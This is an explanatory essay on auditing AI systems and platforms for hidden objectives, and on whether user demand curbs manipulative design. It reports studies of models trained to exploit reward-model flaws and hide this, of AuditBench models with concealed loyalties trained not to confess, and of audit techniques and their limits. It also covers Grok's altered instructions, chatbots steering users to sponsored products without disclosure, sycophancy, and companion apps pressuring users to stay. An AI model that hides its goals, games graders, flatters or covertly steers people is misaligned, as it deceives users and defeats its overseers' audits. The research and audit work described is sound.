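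On May 14, Grok began making remarks about "white genocide", even in reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. The next day xAI said that someone had modified Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had bypassed its review process. The company published the instructions and promised to stop employees from changing them without review and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. People noticed the fault easily because the remarks were so out of place. If the modified instructions had limited the remarks to questions about South Africa, people might have taken much longer to notice.

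On July 12, xAI said that Grok had praised Hitler earlier that month mainly because a change to software separate from the language model had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours. One of these told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. People who read Grok's public instructions had found a different plausible cause, the line about politically incorrect claims. By xAI's account that line was not the main cause, but readers had no way to check this.

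Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's posts came from its training, not its instructions. The programmer Simon Willison saw it in the displayed steps when he asked for a one-word answer on whether Grok supported Israel or the Palestinians. Since no instruction explained it, he guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. A few days later xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction to rely on independent analysis. A cryptographic proof that Grok was running its published instructions would have been valid throughout but would not have revealed the habit. Users could see it in the search log, but many products hide such logs or show only a summary.

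### A model trained to conceal its objective

Anyone who opened the list of searches could see Grok 4's habit. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model had learned to conceal.

The objective concerned reward models, the automated graders used in training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in such graders, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, whether or not it belongs. They trained a language model on fictional documents describing these flaws, and then trained it to exploit most of them. Afterwards it also exploited flaws that the researchers had left out of that second step. It had therefore learned a general goal of doing whatever it believed graders would score highly, even when users would not want it. Finally, the researchers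 trained it not to admit this when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams with access to its parameters and training data all found the objective. Their methods included attacks that provoked revealing answers, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. A team that found a feature related to graders' preferences could then search for the same subject in the training data, which contained the fictional documents.

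The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it failed. The most likely reason is that it had no evidence linking the symptoms. Chocolate in a recipe and oddly named variables in a computer program have no obvious connection. The documents that connected them were in the training data, and the model's replies did not reveal the connection. Because this team lacked both the data and the parameters, the experiment can't show how much each would have helped. Bad luck may also have contributed to the team's failure.

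The researchers later found a technique that might have helped the fourth team. A language model can write either side of a conversation, and they had trained this one to keep its secret only when writing as the assistant. When they had it write the user's next message instead, it revealed information about the flaws. This technique requires control over the raw text the model receives, which ordinary chat apps do not offer.

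### AuditBench

A game with human teams works only once, because players who know the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly released model from Meta, with one of 14 hidden behaviours. A provider or government might want many of these behaviours. One model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others promote themselves, encourage users to become emotionally attached, argue against AI regulation, or give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

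Each behaviour appears in four models because the researchers combined two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model to hide it. Half the models were trained on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other half were trained on 40,000 fictional documents that described it. To stop the models from disclosing the behaviour, the researchers trained them on answers rewritten to leave it out. For half the models, they also penalized the original answers that disclosed it, and this worked better than the rewritten answers alone.

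The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each target, wrote up to 25,000 tokens, and then named ten behaviours the target might be hiding. Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of the ten was right. They ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each set of tools.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
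| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many samples of the model writing as the user | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose first words the auditor chose | 51.6% |
| Summaries of suspicious conversations from another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best arrangements, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts and returned all the results. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with ordinary chat, mostly because it used them badly. It never asked for raw text continuations in two-thirds of the runs where it could have. The tool meant to make models more honest did harm because it led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

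Hidden goals that affect many ordinary answers are easier to find than loyalties that appear only with certain people or subjects. The agent reliably exposed flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through plain questioning. Without extra tools, it rarely discovered that a model favoured Anthropic's researchers, and no tool that examined the model's internals helped. When the agent had a tool that let it make the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to the answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. So a provider that made its assistant slightly too flattering to users in general would run a greater risk of exposure than one that slanted its answers for a small group.

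The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers trained a model as on what the model was hiding. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat there by more than about two percentage points. A provider that deliberately hid a goal would presumably choose a training method that made the goal harder to detect.

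At these detection rates, a clean audit only partly reduces the chance that a system has a hidden loyalty. Suppose one assistant in ten has one, and an audit detects 58% of them and never raises a false alarm. An assistant that passes still has a 4.5% chance of having a hidden loyalty. If the audit detects only 22%, the chance is 8%, hardly lower than the original 10%. Real audits would also raise false alarms. In AuditBench, every model had something to find, and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

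Later investigators should do better, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models at the end of 2026. It is less clear that they would do better against hidden goals that arise more naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their models narrow extra training, which tends to leave recognizable traces in a model's internals. A goal that develops gradually throughout training may leave fainter traces. Models may also behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

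Outsiders have found a state-related slant in at least one model in public use. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, produced code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time when asked for ordinary programs. The rate was about 27% when the prompt added that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the Chinese government's line might have taught it to associate certain subjects with negative traits, which then affected its code. It did not conclude that anyone had ordered this. Repeated testing established the behaviour, but determining whether it was sabotage or a side effect would require records of how DeepSeek trained the model.

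### How much access auditors need

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need to see more than a system's inputs and outputs. An auditor who sees only those can report failures found in testing, but usually can't tell what caused them and has little basis for predicting others. With white-box access, the auditor can search systematically for inputs that produce a given failure, examine internal activity, and retrain a copy to see what abilities or behaviors emerge. The researchers also call for access to information outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

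AuditBench supports part of this argument and weakens another part. Its best tools did not need the model's internals, and the tools that used them slightly worsened results on the models trained more strongly against confessing. But Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that training data may be more useful to an auditor than the parameters, since a document can state plainly what an auditor could only infer from a feature inside a network. For a commercial assistant, the equivalent would be the graders' guidelines and the internal messages that explain why the company chose them. Even AuditBench's "black-box" techniques need more control over the input than most people get from a chat app.

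Providers answer that giving this access is dangerous. A model's parameters fit on a few disks, and a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training it can't recall a stolen copy. Criminals could remove the copy's safeguards. Training data may include private messages. Publishing a ranking system's details helps spammers, and publishing hidden instructions helps people get around them.

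The concern about stolen parameters is a convincing argument against handing over copies, but not against examination itself. The concern about spammers is weaker than it was. In August, X published the ranking weights it had withheld in January, apparently having decided that it could manage the risk. Narayanan argued in 2023 that platforms can detect attempts to game a ranking and design rankings that resist them.

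Providers may also distrust the examiner. In July 2025, French prosecutors who suspected X of manipulating its algorithm asked for access to it and to data on users' posts. X refused, calling the investigation politically motivated and the proposed experts hostile to the company. A platform could call almost any critic hostile, but a government could also use an audit to pressure a platform whose politics it disliked. Assigning examiners at random, as in Gujarat, would address both concerns.

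Companies can give auditors more access than a chat window provides without giving them a copy of the system. An auditor can work on the company's premises, on computers without an internet connection, under a confidentiality agreement. The company can offer an interface that shows the probability of each word, allows raw text or permits retraining, while the parameters stay on its servers. Researchers can also submit a test for the company's servers to run on its data, and receive only the results. For example, an auditor could request the average position of angry posts in the feeds of 100,000 users at reply weights of 10 and 2. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for such remote studies, has tried this last approach with LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion.

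Remote studies depend on the company to run the right code on the right data, and sealed hardware can help here too. Researchers at Cambridge showed in 2025 how an auditor's secret test could be run on a provider's secret model inside a protected processor, which releases only the result and a signed record of what it ran. The provider never sees the test questions, so it cannot train its model on them, and the auditor never receives the model.

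### What users, researchers and regulators can check today

A user can check very little beyond the written objective. X has gone furthest, with a trial page called "Under the Hood". *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes the page as a way for people to check their content for restrictions. Users can download a file that shows whether X applied labels to their account or posts over the past month. Antipov explains that a labelled post can stay visible to the author's followers while it disappears from recommendations to everyone else. The trial began with a random group of accounts at least a year old, and users must have posted at least ten times in the month. The file contains only totals, so a user can't tell from it why a particular post did badly. The page is also designed for people who post, and it offers nothing comparable to a reader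 who wants to know why an angry post came first.

A user can compare an assistant's published instructions with its behavior, and can read its reasoning and searches where the app displays them. Willison needed no special access to catch Grok 4 consulting Musk's posts, but he did have to ask an unusual question. A user who asks only about hotels may never encounter a political slant.

Researchers can do more with open systems. They can run X's small public model, recompute scores with the published weights, and compare releases. With an openly released language model such as Llama or DeepSeek-R1, they have the parameters and can apply every technique in AuditBench, though companies seldom release the training data as well. With ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, they depend mainly on tests of behaviour, which can show that an assistant favours someone, as CrowdStrike's test did for code, but rarely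 why. European researchers can also apply for platforms' internal data under the DSA.

Regulators have the strongest powers, at least in the European Union. In January 2025, the European Commission ordered X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it, to preserve documents about future changes for the rest of the year, and to provide access to some of its technical interfaces. The Commission can also inspect a platform's premises and demand explanations of its algorithms. Since August 2026, it has had similar powers over developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, including requesting a model's source code. A regulator could use these powers to establish that X's servers ran a given reply weight on a given day, or that an assistant's developer rewarded answers that sold subscriptions.

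A regulator has the same imperfect tools as everyone else for examining a system's learned objective, but it can preserve the evidence. Providers retire models after a year or two and overwrite ranking models far more often. If a regulator ordered them to keep sealed copies and training records, auditors who later had better methods could re-examine a model that had influenced millions of people.

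## Whether informed demand reduces manipulative design

Users could leave a manipulative assistant without proving what it had learned to pursue, just as diners can give up on a restaurant without inspecting its kitchen. But for this to reduce manipulation, users have to notice it, mind it and be able to leave, and the provider has to change the design to keep them. If half of all users notice, half of those mind and half of those leave, the provider loses one user in eight. In the earlier example, manipulation raised income per user by 20%, so the provider could lose up to one user in six without losing income, and it would keep the design.

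### Features that sellers hide and qualities that buyers cannot judge

In 2006, the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained why an honest company may keep quiet about its rivals' tricks. Their model concerns products with a cheap part that buyers see and an expensive part that many overlook, such as a printer and its ink.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and most hotels add a $30 fee that half their guests overlook. The other half avoid the fee, but doing so takes effort equivalent to a $5 expense. The fee brings in an average of $15 per guest, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $85. One honest hotel charges $100 and no fee.

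| Guest | Cost at a hotel with the fee | Cost at the honest hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the fee | $115 | $100 |
| Aware of the fee | $90, including $5 of trouble | $100 |

Unaware guests would do better at the honest hotel. But if the hotel explains the fee to them, they can do better still by booking with a rival and avoiding the fee, so the honest hotel would be spending money to educate its rivals' customers. Informed guests benefit from booking with a rival as long as enough other guests remain unaware to keep the advertised price low. They profit from other people's mistakes, rather than protecting everyone else as informed buyers do in Schwartz and Wilde's argument.

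Even careful buyers can't judge some qualities of what they buy. Travellers can see a hotel's price before they book and judge the bed by sleeping in it, but they may never find out whether a hotel the assistant left out would have suited them better. Economists call this a credence quality, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. They had repairs in mind, since a driver whose car runs again can't tell whether it needed the new part. Many effects of feeds and assistants are of this kind. Nobody can compare their political views with the ones they would have held after five years of a different feed. Users depend on someone else to judge such qualities, which is the argument for auditors.

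### Whether people notice steering in an assistant's answers

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early test of advertising inside a chatbot's answers, found that 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, depending on the chatbot version, but fewer recognized them as advertising.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much such steering changes people's choices. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants believed they would receive the book they picked, and they chose it using either a search page or a conversation with one of five leading AI models. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one 20% of the time. To measure detection, they asked participants which books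 the system had favoured and calculated what share of those were really sponsored, scoring anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How the system treated sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
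| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose them compared with the search page. Only 22% of the people whom the chatbot openly tried to persuade reported any bias. About four-fifths of the books named by those who did were sponsored, so the difficulty was in suspecting bias at all. The chatbots praised sponsored books, but sales correlated more closely with how they treated the others, adding caveats or describing them flatly, which is harder for a reader to recognize than a sales pitch.

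The rate was 5.7 percentage points lower with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers tested the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with some 400 people in each group, so they could have missed a modest benefit. The labels showed which books had sponsors but not that the chatbot was disparaging the rest. The result therefore can't show whether the chatbot would still influence people after full disclosure, which is the test for telling persuasion from manipulation.

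*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns against treating the choice of a sponsored product as a measured loss to the user, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random and those books were no worse than the others on average. The loss is clearer in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), where Wu, Liu and colleagues asked 23 models to help people book flights. A hidden instruction encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but did not require it. Given a choice between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price, 18 of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

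The models rarely misstated facts and mostly gave prices, so a careful traveller could have noticed some of the steering toward sponsored flights. But when the models suggested a sponsored flight to someone who had asked to book another, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the least likely to push the expensive flight, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. On average, the models also recommended the expensive flight more often to people who seemed well off (64%) than to people who seemed poor (49%). A well-off user who warned a poorer friend about an assistant might therefore describe behaviour the friend would see less often.

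Wu and colleagues tested models with an instruction they wrote themselves. They did not test the advertising in ChatGPT, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. Their results matter most for travel sites and shops that give a language model their own hidden instructions.

Users who suspect steering can avoid much of it by first asking for a neutral comparison table, a request of about thirty tokens. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models, ten of them openly released. When the user made this request, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the open models and from 53% to zero for two older OpenAI models.

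Asking for a table helps the users who know to do it, but this remedy also fits Gabaix and Laibson's model. A user who learns the trick can keep using a free assistant that steers everyone else, and has less reason to pay for an honest one. A company selling an honest assistant would therefore gain little by teaching people the trick. It gains more by warning them that other assistants carry ads, as Anthropic did in its Super Bowl commercials, because a warning alone does not help them avoid being steered by the assistant they already use.

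### Whether people mind

After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues let participants exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and how the chatbot had tried to steer people, and asked again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points among people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by 1.2 points among those who had used the search page. In the persuasion groups, roughly one in seven of those who had first kept their book changed their minds. The stakes were a few dollars, and people might react differently to a loan or a medical treatment.

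Flattery is harder for the market to correct because people like it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either took their side or did not. Those whose assistant took their side became about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

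They also preferred the assistant that had this effect on them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title reports that they rated its answers 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Some called it "objective" or "free from bias", and these descriptions were about as common for the other assistant. Many of them had therefore not noticed the flattery, and their preference was not informed.

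The comparison probably exaggerates people's taste for flattery. The researchers had instructed the other assistant to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified, so the experiment compared a flattering assistant with a critical one. Participants might have liked a fair-minded assistant just as much. The experiment also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

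Companion apps, which offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, show how a provider can exploit people's attention without driving them away. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model chat with six popular apps and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of them responded with emotional pressure in 37% of cases on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Users create the characters on some of the five apps, so the companies may not have written these lines, but they run the systems that produced them.

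The researchers then tested the lines on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 adults read one of these replies, with a blander goodbye for comparison, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to a goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
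|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every kind of pressure kept people in the chat longer, and enjoyment did not explain it. Some stayed out of curiosity, some out of politeness, and some to scold the companion. The most effective line was the promise of one more thing. People recognized it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, but they didn't mind enough for it to significantly raise their intention to quit.

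A company that looked only at its own figures would drop the clingy and threatening replies and keep the hook. Market pressure would then remove the crudest manipulation and leave the most effective kind. The study tested a single exchange with a fictional app, so it can't show whether people would tire of the hook after hearing it every night for a month. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run, but the study can't show that the replies cause those losses.

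### Whether people can leave

A person can notice a design, dislike it and still keep using the product because everyone else does. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a product market trap, in which many people feel pressed to use a product they would prefer did not exist. They tested for it with more than 1,000 American college students who used TikTok or Instagram.

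*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which students put a price on leaving a platform for four weeks, with real money at stake. In the 2023 draft, students wanted about $59 on average to leave TikTok while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid about $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10. The usual measure of a product's value to consumers uses only the first kind of figure, and by that measure TikTok is a benefit. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found a net loss when they also counted the harm to people who stay off a platform that others use.

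If this holds more widely, informing the users of such a network won't make it less manipulative. Even if every student knew exactly how TikTok holds their attention, each would still lose by leaving alone. Users would have to leave in groups, or the law would have to let them keep their contacts when they leave. The evidence comes from students, who may depend on these two platforms for their social lives more than older adults do. It concerns whether a platform should exist at all, and doesn't show how many students would move to a less manipulative rival if their friends came too.

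A field experiment on Facebook tested whether users respond more mildly, by spending less time on a platform when it shows more ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension on their computers. For some of them, the extension hid ads, which cut the number they saw by 82%. Over six weeks, these users spent only 6% more time on Facebook than a comparison group. The effect stayed small over nineteen weeks, and there was little sign that the extra time came from rivals such as X and Reddit.

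The researchers put the elasticity below 0.1, so a 10% change in the share of ads changes time spent by less than 1%. If people respond as weakly to additional ads, a platform that doubled its ads would lose about 7% of its users' time and still show about 87% more advertising. Its revenue would rise by less than 87%, because advertisers pay less when space is plentiful, but the drop in users' time would do little to stop the platform from adding ads.

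In simulations by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, people react much more strongly to a fee than to ads. The simulated ad-funded Facebook earns about as much as one that charges a subscription, and leaves its users better off. The researchers conclude that advertising survives because people tolerate it, not because platforms exploit them. Nobody in the experiment paid a fee, so this comparison is less certain than the result about hiding ads. It also assumes that the posts stay the same under both models, but most critics of ad-funded feeds object to how advertising affects the ranking of posts.

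Two other results complicate the market view. Another group of users saw the same number of ads, but chosen for other people, and in the long run they spent 13% less time on Facebook. People who say they dislike targeted advertising may still use a service less without it. Facebook also shows very different numbers of ads to different users, and stable differences between people account for 67% of the daily variation. A platform that can show fewer ads to the people most likely to leave has less reason to treat everyone well.

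Assistants are easier to leave than social networks, but they become harder to leave with use. Import tools can carry over saved memories, but the user has to reconnect each email account and calendar and rebuild whatever didn't transfer. OpenAI added group conversations to ChatGPT in November 2025, which gives people a reason to use the same assistant as their colleagues. Companion apps are the hardest to leave, because no rival can offer the same character.

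Switching assistants also achieves little if the next one has the same fault. Cheng and colleagues found that the 11 models they tested endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did, on average. A user who switches to avoid flattery might therefore get it from the new assistant too.

### When providers changed course

Two disputes over GPT-4o in 2025 show that users can influence a model's design, but that their demands are mixed. OpenAI released an update that made the model more flattering on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later, after people had posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business plans. OpenAI later explained that the update had done well in A/B tests, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. Users had apparently liked the update in everyday use, and the backlash came once people saw its answers side by side and made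 fun of them.

OpenAI responded more to public complaints than to a loss of customers. Complaints were enough because anyone could reproduce the flattery, and OpenAI could restore the previous version.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which it had trained to flatter less, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and it soon made GPT-5 warmer. The restored model was not the withdrawn April version, and users missed its writing style as well as its praise. But OpenAI was responding to informed demand, since these users knew both models and chose the more agreeable one. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A small, determined group can therefore push a provider toward more flattery or less.

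Users have not kept ads out of ChatGPT. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that Sam Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. OpenAI has since introduced ads, and ChatGPT still has a huge audience. This suggests that dislike of ads alone won't make a popular assistant lose most of its users. It isn't evidence that people accept manipulation, because a labelled ad is not manipulative in itself.

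Apple's 2021 rule that iPhone apps must ask before tracking people had a much larger effect than most privacy settings. The question takes one sentence, and refusing is as easy as agreeing. When someone refuses, the app has to keep working, and Apple withholds the identifier advertisers had used to recognize the phone. Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue in 2022.

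People could have this effect without leaving Facebook because Apple controlled the phone and could make every app ask the same question. Millions of people refused, though they had never acted on that preference before. Apple also had its own interests, since it sells advertising and did not apply the same procedure to its own apps. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million over how it had applied the rule. The prompt changed what data Meta received from other companies, but not what its feeds optimize. Meta rebuilt its advertising tools to predict people's responses with less outside data.

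In April's GPT-4o dispute and in Apple's case, people knew what they were objecting to and could choose an alternative while giving up almost nothing. One company could also make the change for everyone at once, so success did not depend on each user leaving. Demand fails for different reasons in other cases: shoppers don't notice when a chatbot describes other books without enthusiasm, users of companion apps don't object strongly enough to the tactics that keep them using the apps, and students can't leave TikTok unless their peers leave too.

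### What labels, ratings and required disclosure could add

A label can help people notice a practice, but it can't make them object to it or give them an alternative. Whether they notice also depends on the wording. The label "Sponsored" had little effect in the book experiment. A message such as "this assistant earns more if you choose the first option, and we have told it to recommend that one" would be closer to what the researchers revealed afterwards, which did change some people's minds. Nobody has yet tested whether people would still react to such a message after seeing it many times.

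Ratings can work where buyers can't judge quality for themselves. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene in the window. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. But in 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues traced the apparent fall in illness to a salmonella outbreak that had distorted the earlier figures. The grades clearly changed what restaurants did to earn them, but it is less clear that they protected anyone's health.

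A similar grade for assistants could show how often a model sides with people whom others judge to be in the wrong, or how often it recommends a sponsored flight at twice the price. Independent testers would have to produce this grade. User ratings, like those in app stores, would reward flattery because people rate flattering answers higher.

The testers would need to publish their exact methods, as Maier and colleagues found when they repeated the flight study from its written description. Their first attempt measured the rate of sponsored recommendations at 4.7% instead of about 65% because the AI model that graded the answers ran out of space. Another error made models seem to conceal sponsorship 3% of the time instead of about 96%. Either mistake would have given a badly behaved assistant an excellent grade. A grade would also be valid only until the provider updates the model.

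An accurate grade for an AI assistant helps only with faults that people want to avoid. Many travellers would probably avoid an assistant known for recommending overpriced flights. But as many users might seek out a flattering assistant as avoid it, though some would presumably choose a less flattering one for marriage advice than for casual conversation. Parents, schools and employers, who choose assistants for other people, may give a flattery score more weight than individual users do.

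Regulators could also require assistants to show a comparison table, with prices, whenever a sponsored product is among the options. In the flight test, asking for such a table nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations. With this rule, people who don't know to ask for one would get the same benefit, and providers could no longer profit from their ignorance. But the flight test was an easy case, with two similar flights and one large difference in price. For hotels, the provider could still decide which ones to include and which features to compare.

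A table also does nothing about products that are harmful in themselves. Wu and colleagues told models to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high cost, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Every model they report on except Claude Opus 4.5 recommended these lenders to people in financial trouble more than 60% of the time. When Maier and colleagues repeated the test, the two OpenAI models recommended them in all 200 trials. A neutral table of payday lenders would help someone in financial trouble find the cheapest one, but the better advice might be not to borrow from any of them.
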